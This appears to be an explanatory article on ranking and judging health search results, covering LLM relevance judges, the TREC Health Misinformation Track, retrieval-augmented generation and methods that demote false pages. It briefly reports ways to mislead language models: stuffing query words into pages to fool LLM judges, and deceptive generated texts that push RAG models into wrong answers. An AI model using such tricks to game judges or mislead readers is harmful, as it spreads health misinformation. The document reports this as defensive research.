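The case for replacing human assessors is that they often disagree with each other, as they did in Ellen Voorhees's study, so it would be odd to require a machine to agree perfectly with one person. LinkedIn's main judge agrees with experts almost as much as they agree with each other. Rokon and colleagues report that their judge had 89.1% agreement with trained annotators on 100,000 pairs. It uses a chain of three fine-tuned models, with low-confidence pairs passed to a larger model at each step.

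General-purpose models did much worse on Walmart's pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 68.2% of the time, and Claude 3 agreed 70.1% of the time. Both models are old, and Rokon and colleagues point out that neither was trained on Walmart's labels. LinkedIn got good results from o3 without fine-tuning it, so a detailed policy may partly substitute for fine-tuning.

Agreement figures don't show what kind of mistakes a judge makes. Rokon and colleagues argue that the remaining 11% disagreement is tolerable, because a model trained on enough noisy labels can do nearly as well as one trained on clean labels. That is reasonable if the errors are scattered, but a single judge is likely to make the same mistake on every similar page. In the antibiotics example, the share of human raters who missed the false claim determined which page came first. With a single LLM judge, the share of judgments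 that miss the claim may be close to 0% or 100%.

Language models are known to make the mistake of rewarding pages for repeating the query. In 2024, Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues inserted query words into random and irrelevant passages and found that these words strongly influenced the labels the models gave. They also found that some models agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other, so the weakness had not shown up in measures of overall agreement. The owner of a page with false claims could exploit it by copying likely questions into the text.

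Walmart's engineers teach their retrieval model to resist this kind of word matching by training it on products that share words with the query but that the judge has marked as irrelevant. This only works if the judge doesn't also mistake shared words for relevance.

Testing a ranker with the same judge that trained it can also hide the judge's errors. At LinkedIn, the smaller judge trained the model that helps select jobs, then supplied the relevance scores for testing it. By that judge's labels, the model's NDCG for the top five results was 0.968. If the judge overrates some kind of result, the model learns to favour it and the score rises. In the antibiotics example, a judge that gave the false page a 3 would train a ranker to put that page first, then give the ranking an NDCG of 1. The rise in daily users doesn't depend on the judge, but it measures how much people use LinkedIn, not whether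 the results were right.

A subtler version of this problem affects the human labels. The first improvement in Le and colleagues' agreement figure, from 0.67 to 0.71, came from correcting human labels that differed from the language model's. Experts approved the corrections, which may well have been right. But checking labels only where people and the model disagree can't find the mistakes they share.

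Separate human labels are a good safeguard. Christakopoulou and colleagues measured Apple's ranker against human grades that they had not used to train or test the judge. Rokon and colleagues tested their model on 30,000 queries that outside annotators had labelled. Training on the judge's labels gave an NDCG of 0.923 for the top ten results, up from 0.878 for the previous version, which was trained on clicks. The share of results in the lowest grade, "embarrassing", fell from 8.7% to 3.5%. This is strong evidence that LLM labels can be better training data than clicks, at least for matching products to searches.

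### Pages that are relevant but false

None of these company studies tested how an LLM judge grades a page that answers the query directly but incorrectly. They studied searches for apps, jobs, people and products. LinkedIn's team deliberately had its judge assess only whether a result matches the meaning of the query.

The standard labels for web search wouldn't reveal the problem either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) criticises MS MARCO and TREC's Web and Deep Learning collections for recording only topical relevance and overlooking misinformation. A judge could match those labels perfectly while giving false pages the top grade. Direct tests of how LLM judges grade such pages are hard to find, so it's unclear how often this happens.

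Like ReasonRank, a language model prompted to judge only relevance may favour a page that says antibiotics cure colds, even if it has learned that they don't. Fine-tuning the model on grades from raters who missed such false claims would teach it to miss them too.

On the other hand, LinkedIn's judge was good at finding evidence that people had overlooked in long documents. A judge that read the medical review to its last paragraph might give it a 3, the same as the false page, and those equal scores would not train the ranker to put the false page higher.

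A company could also instruct its judge to lower the grade of any page that makes a false claim. That would probably work for colds and antibiotics, where the evidence is settled and widely published. It would be less reliable for a new drug, or for a question where medical advice had changed since the model was trained. Researchers could measure the difference by having a judge grade the relevance of pages labelled helpful or harmful in TREC's health misinformation collections, then comparing the results.

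## Tests of whether rankers put harmful health pages first

The antibiotics pages were invented. Testing how rankers treat real pages that make false claims requires questions with known answers and labels that record more than relevance. TREC ran such a test every year from 2019 to 2022, first as the Decision Track and then as the Health Misinformation Track. Each year, research groups submitted their systems' rankings, which TREC calls runs, for a set of health questions.

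### Questions with a known answer

Each question, or topic, asks whether a treatment works for a condition. The TREC Health Misinformation Track website gives the example "Is dexamethasone a good treatment for croup?", whose answer is yes. Other topics asked about putting ice on a burn and rubbing WD-40 on arthritic joints (no to both). The organisers settled each answer in advance from a web page they considered credible, which for WD-40 was on the manufacturer's own site.

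The pages came from a different source almost every year. In 2020 the track used news stories from January to April 2020 and asked only about COVID-19, on which medical opinion was still changing. The organisers mention an early suggestion that ibuprofen might make the disease worse. In 2021 and 2022 they used a collection of more than a billion English web pages from April 2019.

According to NIST's *2019 Decision (Health Misinformation) Track* (2020), topics in the track's first year could have the answer "inconclusive". By 2021 every treatment was labelled either helpful or unhelpful, which makes scoring easier but doesn't suit a treatment with mixed evidence.

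NIST's assessors graded the pages. In 2021 they gave each page up to three labels:

- Usefulness: whether the page would help someone decide about the treatment. A page is "very useful" if it directly addresses the question.
- Supportiveness: whether the page would encourage the treatment, discourage it or do neither.
- Credibility: low, good or excellent.

*TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track Assessing Guidelines* (2021) told assessors to ignore errors and possible harm when grading a page's usefulness, because people who find misinformation often don't recognise it and do find it useful. Assessors did not judge whether a page was correct, so they didn't need to know the right answer. An assessor should therefore grade page A, which gives a blunt "yes" to antibiotics for a cold, as very useful. This usefulness grade is close to what an ordinary relevance label records.

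A program then worked out whether a page was correct by comparing its supportiveness with the organisers' answer. A page is correct if it encourages a treatment that works or discourages one that doesn't, and incorrect if it does the opposite.

The guidelines separate credibility from correctness less cleanly. They borrow ideas from Google's manual for raters, such as checking the author's qualifications and the publisher, but they also tell assessors to mark down claims that contradict well-known medical consensus. An assessor who knew a page was false could therefore rate it as less credible.

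### From three labels to two lists

Clarke, Maistro and Smucker explain in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* how the organisers combined the labels into one order of preference. Where the table gives two values, the higher is for very useful pages and the lower for useful pages.

| Preference value | Correctness | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or 11 | Correct | Excellent |
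| 10 or 9 | Correct | Good |
| 8 or 7 | Correct | Low |
| 6 or 5 | Neutral | Excellent |
| 4 or 3 | Neutral | Good |
| 2 or 1 | Neutral | Low |
| 0 | Not judged, because the page is not useful | Not judged |
| −1 | Incorrect | Low |
| −2 | Incorrect | Good |
| −3 | Incorrect | Excellent |

In this order, an off-topic page ranks above an incorrect one, and a false page from a source that looks excellent ranks last. In the antibiotics example, the medical review, B, would get 12. The general page on colds, C, might get 3, and the off-topic page, D, would get 0. The false page, A, would get −1 on an obscure site and −3 on a respected hospital's site.

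The organisers split the order into two lists. The helpful list contains every page with a positive value, highest first, so it includes neutral pages as well as correct ones. The harmful list contains every page with a negative value, worst first. For the antibiotics query, the helpful list is B then C, and the harmful list is A.

*Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, describes how the rules changed in the final year. Pages were ordered by their usefulness and the answer they gave, with no separate credibility grade. The worst pages were now those judged very useful but incorrect. Assessors also compared the best correct pages with each other to pick up to ten favourites per topic.

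### The compatibility measure

The track scores a run by how closely it resembles the helpful list and how closely it resembles the harmful one. A good run resembles only the helpful list. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020) introduced the measure, called compatibility, in *Assessing top-k preferences* to reward rankers for putting the very best results in the right order. Grades often can't distinguish among those results. For the question "What foods contain high levels of iron?", 55 passages in one TREC test received the top grade, though some were plainly better than others.

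Compatibility needs only an ideal ordering of the pages, whereas NDCG needs a gain for each label. It measures how similar the run is to the ideal list, using rank-biased overlap. At each depth k, a program counts the pages that appear in the top k of both lists and divides by k. It then adds up these shares, giving each depth less weight than the one before. If several pages are tied in the ideal list, the program puts them in whichever order best matches the run.

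Suppose the weight shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each depth and the program compares only the first four ranks. At depths 1 to 4, the order A, B, C, D has overlaps of 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2 with the helpful list B, C. Multiplying these by the weights 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512 and adding the results gives 1.083. An order that starts with B and C gets 2.483, the highest possible total, so the helpful score for A, B, C, D is 1.083 divided by 2.483, or 0.436. The next table lists the helpful scores of other orders, along with their NDCG under the original relevance labels, where the false page has a 3.

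| Order | NDCG | Helpful | Harmful | Helpful minus harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.000 | 0.436 | 1.000 | −0.564 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.843 | 0.839 | 0.426 | 0.413 |
| B, C, D, A | 0.708 | 1.000 | 0.074 | 0.926 |
| B, C, D (A removed) | 0.387 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

In each successive row of the table, the false page ranks lower, NDCG falls, and the difference between the helpful and harmful scores rises.

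A low harmful score means little by itself, because a run can get one by finding hardly any helpful or harmful pages. *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022), a participant's paper, points to one such run, whose helpful score was only 0.006. Subtracting the harmful score from the helpful score deals with this, but it assumes that a point of harm matters as much as a point of help.

### Whether better relevance ranking raises harmful pages

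The organisers wrote 50 topics for 2021, half on helpful treatments and half on unhelpful ones. Seven groups submitted 71 runs. The organisers' baseline, plain BM25, had a helpful score of 0.122 and a harmful score of 0.144, so its results resembled the harmful list slightly more than the helpful one. An empty results page would have scored 0 on the difference measure, which is better than the baseline and 19 of the 41 automatic runs (those that used only the query or question and no human help).

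Two groups submitted both a BM25 run and a version re-ranked by a transformer that predicts "true" or "false" for relevance. Comparing each group's two runs gives the most direct evidence on whether better relevance ranking also raises harmful pages. The University of Waterloo's h2oloo group also tried adding a second model that compares pages in pairs, and it submitted runs with the same names in 2022. The differences below are as published, so a few are off by 0.001 because of rounding.

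| Group and year | Ranker | Helpful | Harmful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h2oloo, 2021 | BM25 | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| | Re-ranked for relevance | 0.195 | 0.153 | 0.043 |
| | Same, plus pairwise model | 0.203 | 0.168 | 0.034 |
| Webis, 2021 | BM25 | 0.122 | 0.145 | −0.023 |
| | Re-ranked for relevance | 0.128 | 0.145 | −0.017 |
| h2oloo, 2022 | BM25 | 0.199 | 0.149 | 0.050 |
| | Re-ranked for relevance | 0.276 | 0.194 | 0.081 |
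| | Same, plus pairwise model | 0.266 | 0.189 | 0.077 |

In h2oloo's runs, harmful pages rose in the rankings along with helpful ones. Re-ranking for relevance raised the harmful score by 24% in 2021 and by 30% in 2022. The increase makes sense given how the assessors defined usefulness. BM25 retrieves many pages that mention the treatment without addressing the question. A better ranker replaces them with pages that do address it, and some of those give the wrong answer.

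But the helpful score rose more, by 50% in 2021 and 39% in 2022, so the difference between the two scores improved in both years. In Webis's runs, the harmful score didn't rise, and the helpful score barely changed. On average, these rankers favoured helpful pages over harmful ones without being trained to do so. The antibiotics example, in which the false page is the most relevant, isn't typical of the track's topics.

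Whether raising both scores improves the results depends on how much harm a harmful page does compared with the good a helpful page does. In 2021, h2oloo's re-ranker raised the helpful score by 0.065 and the harmful score by 0.030, so it made the results worse if a point of harm matters more than about 2.2 times as much as a point of help. For the 2022 run, the threshold is about 1.7. For some treatments, one harmful page could do more damage than two helpful pages can repair.

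There are also signs that optimizing further for relevance can bring diminishing returns. In 2021 the pairwise model added 0.008 to h2oloo's helpful score and 0.015 to its harmful score, giving the resulting run the highest harmful score of all 71. Another Waterloo group's run had the second highest, 0.167. For that run, people searched for relevant pages and judged them, and a program used their judgments to score the rest. In 2022, however, the pairwise model slightly lowered both scores.

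Other runs had lower harmful scores because their designers aimed for something besides relevance. One group ran ordinary BM25 on a smaller collection, filtered to keep trustworthy medical sites, and scored 0.164 for helpful and 0.123 for harmful. Another combined separate estimates of usefulness, supportiveness and credibility, and scored 0.137 for helpful and 0.095 for harmful. But in *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021), merging relevance, credibility and misinformation scores made every run more helpful without making any of them less harmful.

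The best runs of 2021 scored about 0.298 for helpful pages and 0.040 for harmful ones. They used Vera, a system built to demote harmful pages, and the runs' designers had given it the organisers' answers. These runs beat one in which people searched by hand for correct pages (0.264 and 0.055). In 2022 the organisers kept the answers secret until the evaluation was over, and the best run, also based on Vera, still scored 0.350 and 0.089.

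A side task in 2022 suggests that secrecy mattered less by then because systems could predict most of the answers themselves. Groups had to predict the answer to each of the 50 questions, and a run named after GPT-3 got 86% right with no human help. It answered "yes" for only 4% of the treatments that don't work, but "no" for 24% of those that do.

### How far to trust the scores

The averages are based on few topics. In 2021, assessors ran out of time and judged only 35 of the 50 topics, even though they looked at just the top 20 pages of each run in the pool. The organisers then dropped three topics for which assessors had found no harmful pages, which left 32. In 2022, the same steps reduced 50 topics to 37. The published tables include no margins of error, and a difference of 0.01 between two runs could easily come from a handful of topics.

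Leaving out topics without harmful pages also means that the scores only show how rankers behave when there is something harmful to find. The organisers also chose the questions so that half the treatments don't work. The scores therefore don't measure how often an ordinary person searching for health advice meets a harmful page.

Unjudged pages distort these scores, as they do NDCG. An unjudged false page adds nothing to the harmful score, even at the top of a ranking. This matters most for rankers developed after the track ended, which will look safer than they are if they return false pages that none of the original systems returned.

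### Predicting which queries are risky

A search engine that could predict which queries were likely to return harmful pages could warn the user, suggest different wording, or send the query to a slower and safer ranker. In *Query Harmfulness Prediction (QHP)*, Carrera, Fernández-Pichel and Losada tried to make this prediction from the words of the query alone. They compared two approaches. The first uses statistics, such as how rare the query's words are, that researchers already use to predict whether a search will go well. In the second, GPT-4o rates the query from 1 to 5 for qualities such as controversy, ambiguity and conflicting information.

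They then measured how well each prediction correlated with the harmful score of the results. For BM25 on the 2021 topics, the correlation was 0.369 for GPT-4o's rating of conflicting information and 0.201 for the best word statistic. On the 2022 topics, it was 0.445 for GPT-4o's ambiguity rating and 0.208 for the best word statistic. A correlation of 0.445 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in harmful score between queries, so an engine that relied on this rating would miss many risky queries and give many needless warnings.

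The results were mostly weaker for MiniLM, a neural re-ranker, and the best correlation on the 2022 topics fell to 0.312. This is a drawback because neural rankers are the ones that operators of a modern search engine would want to check.

The word statistics did better on a third collection, CLEF 2016, where one reached 0.369 and GPT-4o's best rating reached 0.308. But the labels there rate trustworthiness from 0 to 100, and Carrera and colleagues counted anything below 20 as harmful. More than half of the relevant pages met that definition, so a statistic that predicts whether a search will find relevant pages also predicts whether it will find "harmful" ones. In the TREC collections, by contrast, many queries have fewer than 20 harmful pages. The predictions were more reliable for the queries with the most harmful results, where a warning would be most useful.

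### When a language model reads the results

In retrieval-augmented generation, which is increasingly common, a language model writes an answer from the top search results, so the ranker determines which evidence the model receives. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* describes a test in which researchers gave six models pages from the 2020 and 2021 tracks. They used only topics that had at least one page of each kind, 22 from 2020 and 27 from 2021. Assessors had rated the harmful pages from 2021 as good or excellent for credibility, so these pages were convincing misinformation.

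The models answered each question first with no page and then with a single page. Another language model classified each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the official answer. The table shows the share of correct answers to neutrally worded questions on the 2021 topics.

| Model | No page | Helpful page | Harmful page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% |
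| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% |

When given one harmful page, every model was wrong more often than right, including on questions it could answer without a page. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3 8B, a harmful page lowered accuracy by more than twice as much as a helpful page raised it. For the other three models, the two effects were closer in size. If every retrieved page were either helpful or harmful, GPT-4.1 would need a helpful one about 85% of the time to match its accuracy with no page. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered fewer questions correctly without a page, would need one only 56% of the time. These thresholds are rough because the figures with no page come from 27 questions.

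The models were harder to mislead on the COVID-19 topics. When given a harmful page, GPT-4.1 answered correctly 70.3% of the time and GPT-5 80.2%. The researchers suggest that developers had trained the models more carefully on a subject that drew so much public attention. Training may not be the whole explanation, because the COVID-19 pages also differed from the others in coming from news sites.

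The question's wording also affected GPT-4.1's score. When the model was given no page, its score on the 2021 topics fell from 88.9% to 66.7% if the question assumed the wrong answer. Adding a helpful page raised it to 93.0%.

Rankers can also place texts written to deceive above helpful pages. The researchers tested six kinds of deceptive text, all generated by language models. With the most effective kind, GPT-4.1 gave the right answer only 4.4% of the time. In another test, a relevance ranker chose ten passages from a pool with six deceptive texts for every helpful page, and GPT-4.1 answered 13.0% of the neutral questions correctly. Few real searches would have a pool that bad, but the result shows that a model given ten passages won't necessarily find the good one.

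Including accurate pages improved the answers. When eight of the ten passages were helpful, GPT-4.1's answers were nearly always right. When eight were harmful or deceptive, its score on the 2021 topics fell as low as 4%, even if the question's wording pointed towards the right answer. With one helpful and one misleading page, the order made little difference. The top position matters a great deal to a person reading down a list, but these models seem to be affected more by which pages are included.

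A later study, *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026), tested general knowledge instead of health topics. It used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Without any passages, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and a small LLaMA-3.1 model answered 49. Yigit-Sert then gave each model three passages per question and counted how often it dropped a previously correct answer.

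| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

More false passages generally led to more lost answers, and the wrong answers also sounded more confident. Surprisingly, both models lost around 40% of their correct answers even with no false passages (first row), whereas a helpful page had improved every model's score in the health study. The results probably differ because of how the researchers chose the accurate pages. TREC's assessors had read the health pages and judged them useful for the question. Yigit-Sert took short Wikipedia extracts that matched the words of the question and its answer, and expected them to contain the right information without checking each one. Some were probably true but didn't answer the question. If so, a ranker that feeds a language model has to keep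 out such passages as well as false ones, because either can make the model lose a correct answer.

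## Training rankers to prefer correct pages

To rank correct pages higher, an engineer can change the labels, the loss, the page features, or the ranker's output scores. All of these changes require some estimate of which pages are correct. The systems that reduced harmful results most started from the official answer to each question, which a search engine usually doesn't have.

### Changing the labels

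Suppose a rater grades the antibiotics pages for correctness as well as relevance. The false page, A, drops from 3 to 0, and the medical review, B, rises from 2 to 3. C stays at 1 and D at 0. The untrained model's order, B, A, C, D, now has an NDCG of 0.983 instead of 0.843, and the NDCG of A, B, C, D falls from 1 to 0.644. RankNet's formula stays the same, but it now pushes the false page down by 0.89 instead of up by 1.23, and the review up by 0.50 instead of down by 0.50.

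A grade of 0 only makes the false page as bad as the off-topic one. TREC's organisers went further and gave harmful pages negative values. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, these values ran from −2 to 4 in 2020 and covered a longer range in 2021. NDCG's usual gain, 2^label − 1, barely separates harmful pages from off-topic ones. A label of −3 has a gain of −0.875, less than one point below an off-topic page, while a label of 3 has a gain of 7. RankNet avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the labels. If A's label is below D's, RankNet adds the pair "D above A", which pushes A down by a further 0.88.

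Labelling pages for correctness can take fairly little work. TREC (2022) only needed its assessors to record which answer each page gave to a question, so a single decision about the correct answer was enough to label every page for that question.

It is harder to get a ranker to apply what it has learned to new questions. In *CiTIUS at the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, Fernández-Pichel, Prada-Corral and colleagues tried to train a model to predict whether a passage answers a question correctly. They tested nine language models, using TREC's judgments from 2019 and 2020. The correctness score was no more useful for ranking than estimates of credibility or readability, and they left it out of their final system. Those models were small by today's standards. The wording alone doesn't show that "antibiotics cure colds" is false, but a larger model with a good deal of medical knowledge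 might do better.

### Changing the loss

An engineer could also leave the relevance labels alone and add a cost for every false page that outscores a correct one. Take RankNet with only pages A and B, where the relevance labels put A first. The extra cost is:

λ × log(1 + exp(s_A − s_B))

Here λ controls how much correctness counts relative to relevance. The two pushes cancel when the review (B) leads the false page (A) by log λ. The false page stays ahead if λ is below 1, and the pages tie if λ is 1. With λ at 3, the review finishes 1.10 points ahead, the same lead it would have if three raters caught the false claim for every one who missed it.

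Some systems train the ranker on a target that combines relevance with other measures. *+VeriRel* (2025) describes one for scientific fact-checking. A verification model estimates the probabilities that a document supports a claim, refutes it, or doesn't contain enough information to do either. The system adds the probabilities of support and refutation, combines the sum with a relevance score, and trains a ranker using the result and human-labelled evidence. This favours documents that either support or refute the claim. For the claim that antibiotics cure colds, a false page supporting it and a review refuting it would both score well, so the method wouldn't by itself rank the review first.

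### Adding features

Features for credibility are easier to compute than features for correctness. The classifier in *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* uses a page's reading level, the number of style definitions in its code, its domain ending (such as .edu or .gov) and its PageRank, a measure of how many well-linked pages link to it. The paper explicitly assumes that popular pages are reliable.

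*Evaluating Factual Density in Multi-Source RAG* (2026) proposes a signal that is closer to correctness. A program splits a document into individual claims, estimates which are verified, and counts the verified claims relative to the document's length. Pages dense with verified facts would then outrank pages that merely match the query's words. But a page could state twenty true facts about colds and one false claim about antibiotics, and still have a high density.

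Adding a credibility feature to a ranker does little if the labels are still relevance grades. Training sets the feature's weight by how well it predicts those grades, so the ranker will use it only to the extent that raters gave credible pages higher grades.

### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest change leaves the trained ranker alone and adjusts its output:

final score = relevance − w × probability of being false

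Suppose the relevance scores are 3 for the false page and 2 for the review, and a detector gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of being false. The review ranks above the false page once the penalty weight w exceeds 1.25. If the probabilities are instead 0.6 and 0.4, w has to exceed 5, so a weak detector needs a much heavier penalty to reorder the pages.

A true page that the detector wrongly gives 0.9 falls just as far as the false one. How often this happens depends on how common false pages are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of false pages and, by mistake, 10% of true ones. If 20 of 1,000 pages are false, it flags 18 false pages and 98 true ones. If 500 are false, it flags 450 false pages and 50 true ones. A penalty therefore makes the most sense for queries where false pages are common, and applying it to every search could demote more true pages than false ones.

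### How Vera works

The best-known system of this kind is Vera, from the University of Waterloo. Pradeep, Ma and colleagues, in *H2oloo at TREC 2020*, describe the version they entered in TREC's COVID-19 year:

1. BM25 retrieves 1,000 news articles for the question.
2. A language model called monoT5, trained on MS MARCO and then on its medical questions, reads each article in overlapping passages of six sentences. The article's relevance score is the score of its best passage.
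3. A second model, LabelT5, reads the question and that passage and outputs "true", "weak" or "false". "True" means that the passage calls the treatment effective and "false" that it calls it ineffective. "Weak" covers everything else.
4. If the official answer is yes, a program ranks the articles by their probability of "true". If the answer is no, it ranks them by their probability of "false".

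LabelT5 predicts what a page claims, which is much easier than predicting whether the claim is correct. It would therefore label the false antibiotics page "true" and the medical review "false". The program puts the review first only because it has the official answer, "no".

The team also tried rewriting the question as a statement of the right answer, such as "X can not cure COVID-19", before scoring relevance. The table shows their main results, measured with TREC's helpful and harmful compatibility scores.

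| Run | Uses the official answer | Helpful | Harmful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | No | 0.368 | 0.120 | 0.248 |
| Re-ranked for relevance | No | 0.440 | 0.113 | 0.327 |
| Re-ranked, with the answer in the query | Yes | 0.511 | 0.075 | 0.436 |
| Same, plus pairwise model | Yes | 0.549 | 0.080 | 0.469 |
| LabelT5 alone | Yes | 0.449 | 0.015 | 0.434 |
| Average of LabelT5 and relevance with the answer | Yes | 0.490 | 0.016 | 0.474 |

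Rewriting the query cut the harmful score by a third and raised the helpful score, with no new training. Averaging in LabelT5 removed most of the remaining harm and lowered the helpful score by about 4%. Compared with the pairwise run, the averaged run's helpful score was 0.059 lower and its harmful score was 0.064 lower, so it is clearly better only if reducing harm matters more than increasing help.

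A later paper on the system, *Vera* (2021), reports that the best run finished 19.2 points (out of 100) ahead of the second-best on the track's main measure, a 68% improvement. The second-best run was presumably another group's, because the team's own pairwise run was only half a point behind the best. The paper also reports that models trained on MS MARCO might promote harmful misinformation, even though most of that collection is credible.

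Vera's lead depends heavily on having the answer. In TREC's 2021 *Health Misinformation Track results*, a Vera run with the official answers had a harmful score of 0.031, 80% lower than the same group's relevance re-ranker. In TREC's 2022 results, a Vera run without the answers had a harmful score of 0.116, only 40% lower than the re-ranker's, and a helpful score of 0.321, which was higher than the re-ranker's. The group also submitted answer predictions under Vera's name, and TREC marked 68% of them correct. The predictions were "yes" for 48% of the questions whose answer was no.

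### Predicting the answer

A search engine could avoid this problem by working out the answer first. In *Learning Trustworthy Web Sources to Derive Correct Answers and Reduce Health Misinformation*, Zhang, Vakili Tahami and colleagues (2022) used health questions with known answers, originally from White and Hassan's research on treatment searches, to learn which websites tend to be right. Their system then predicts the answer to a new question from what those sites say about it. For example, if two obscure sites say "yes" with a weight of 0.4 each and a reliable medical site says "no" with a weight of 1.5, the system predicts "no".

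The system got 76% of the 2021 answers right. Ranking pages by how well they agreed with its predictions gave a difference of 0.129 between helpful and harmful scores. The best automatic run in the 2021 track had reached 0.043, and the best run that used the official answers had reached 0.259, so predicted answers closed about 40% of the gap between those two runs. The method still needs training questions whose answers people have already settled. It also assumes that a site that was right about those questions will be right about new ones.

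For 2022 the same Waterloo group added a formula that takes account of how sure the system is. As Vakili Tahami, Zhang and Smucker, in *UWaterlooMDS at the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, describe its effect, a page that agrees with the predicted answer can have its relevance score nearly doubled, and one that strongly disagrees falls almost to zero. A formula that does this is:

new score = 2 × relevance / (1 + exp(−α × page's answer × predicted answer))

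Both answers are numbers, positive for "yes" and negative for "no", and further from zero when the model is more confident. The parameter α controls the strength of the effect. Suppose α is 0.2, the page's answer is 5 and the system's prediction is −4. The formula multiplies the page's score by 0.036. If the prediction is only −0.5, the multiplier is 0.76, so a wrong prediction does much less damage when the system is unsure.

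Although only 66% of the predicted answers were right, with α at 0.1 the helpful score rose from 0.217 to 0.242 and the harmful score fell from 0.209 to 0.153.

People did better at finding the answers: two members of the team searched Google, compared notes and got 94% right. They then hand-picked about ten correct pages per question. The resulting ranking had the group's best helpful score, 0.284, but its harmful score was still 0.140, probably because the pages below the hand-picked ones, including false ones, were still in order of relevance.

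Language models offer a quicker way to get an answer. Fernández-Pichel, Prada-Corral and colleagues added "Yes/No?" to each 2022 question and gave it to GPT-3, which answered 76% correctly. Taking the answer from Google's top result was correct for 62% of the questions, and accepting "yes" only when both sources gave that answer was correct for 80%.

Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024), in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, repeated the comparison on 150 TREC questions with four search engines and seven language models. The search engines' results answered 50–70% correctly and the language models about 80%. Much of the search engines' shortfall came from pages that gave no clear answer, and 80–90% of the results that did answer were right.

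The accuracy of some of the language models fell from 90% to 75% or less when the wording of the prompt changed. On 2–6% of the questions in each year's set, every model was wrong. GPT-4, for instance, answered that evening primrose oil might help eczema, contrary to the clinical evidence. All these models are old now, and newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes.

### What the combined scores cost

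Several groups combined separate scores for relevance, credibility and correctness. The Copenhagen group's correctness score came from a model that predicts whether a page agrees or disagrees with a statement. Like Vera, the group used the official answers. It combined the three scores by averaging them, measuring each page's distance from the best score on all three, or adding up 1/(60 + rank) over the three rankings.

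With equal weights for all three, the harmful score fell only from 0.145 to 0.139. Ranking the top 200 pages by credibility alone cut it to 0.083 but lowered the helpful score from 0.407 to 0.339.

*DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* describes a system from a Geneva group that had no official answers, so it inferred them from the retrieved pages. If most of the top pages supported a treatment, the system treated "yes" as the correct answer and gave negative scores to pages that supported "no". It used credible sites to break ties. This method fails on the questions where help is most needed, because when most of the retrieved pages are wrong, it demotes the correct ones.

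Six of the group's seven runs had lower helpful scores than plain BM25. The seventh, which combined every model, improved on BM25 in both respects, with a difference of 0.041. But when the researchers later tested the parts separately, one relevance model alone had a difference of 0.053.

The table shows how each method changed the ranking it started from. Geneva is compared with the organisers' BM25 run. The years and starting points differ, so only large gaps between methods are meaningful.

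| Method | Source of the answer | Change in helpful score | Change in harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility alone (Copenhagen) | None | −17% | −43% |
| A small weight on credibility (Fernández-Pichel and colleagues) | None | −28% | −29% |
| Three scores combined, least harmful run (Geneva) | Vote among pages | −11% | −47% |
| Answer in the query (Fernández-Pichel and colleagues) | GPT-3 | −5% | −32% |
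| Agreement with the answer (Copenhagen) | Official | −5% | −24% |
| LabelT5 averaged with relevance (Pradeep and colleagues) | Official | −4% | −78% |

Methods that compare a page with an answer lost few helpful pages, while the credibility methods lost many more. The method in the second row gave credibility a weight of only 5%, chosen because it had worked on the previous year's questions, and removed helpful and harmful pages at almost the same rate. Credibility scores are a poor substitute for an available answer, but they can still be useful for questions where nobody can supply one.

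### Changing the link graph

Another approach uses the links between sites rather than the content of their pages. Search engines have long ranked a site higher when other sites link to it, so some site owners pay for links. Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions*, studied link schemes, which are sites that create on the order of 100,000 links to push other sites up the rankings. Unreliable news sites benefit from these schemes more than reliable ones do.

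Carragher and colleagues took 3,211 news sites that reviewers had labelled for reliability. They used a fifth of the "unreliable" labels to find 250 link schemes, then simulated ignoring every link from them. A regression model of how links relate to traffic predicted that unreliable sites would lose 35% of their search traffic and reliable ones 11%. When they also gave less weight to links that a site repeats on many of its pages, the predicted losses were 32% and 5%. Nobody has tried the change on a live search engine.

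The effects were smaller on a map of the web with 93.9 million sites and 1.6 billion links. The researchers expanded their list of link schemes with Anti-TrustRank, an algorithm that starts from known bad sites and follows links backwards to the sites that link to them. Ignoring links from the longer list lowered the PageRank of unreliable news sites by 10% and of reliable ones by 2%. It also lowered the PageRank of 2.8 million sites of all kinds by more than 10%. Wikipedia was among the ten sites the algorithm rated most suspicious. A stricter definition of a link scheme reduced the losses to 5% for unreliable news sites and 1% for reliable ones.

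To promote trusted sites, the researchers recalculated PageRank with reliable news sites as the starting point. The reliable sites' scores rose more than 600-fold, but the unreliable sites' scores also rose almost fivefold, because PageRank passes scores along links and sites of every kind are only a few links from a major newspaper.

The link method has an advantage over a truth score because it penalises a site for a practice that search engines already forbid, regardless of the site's content. For the same reason, it does not penalise a false page whose links are legitimate.

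### Who decides what is true

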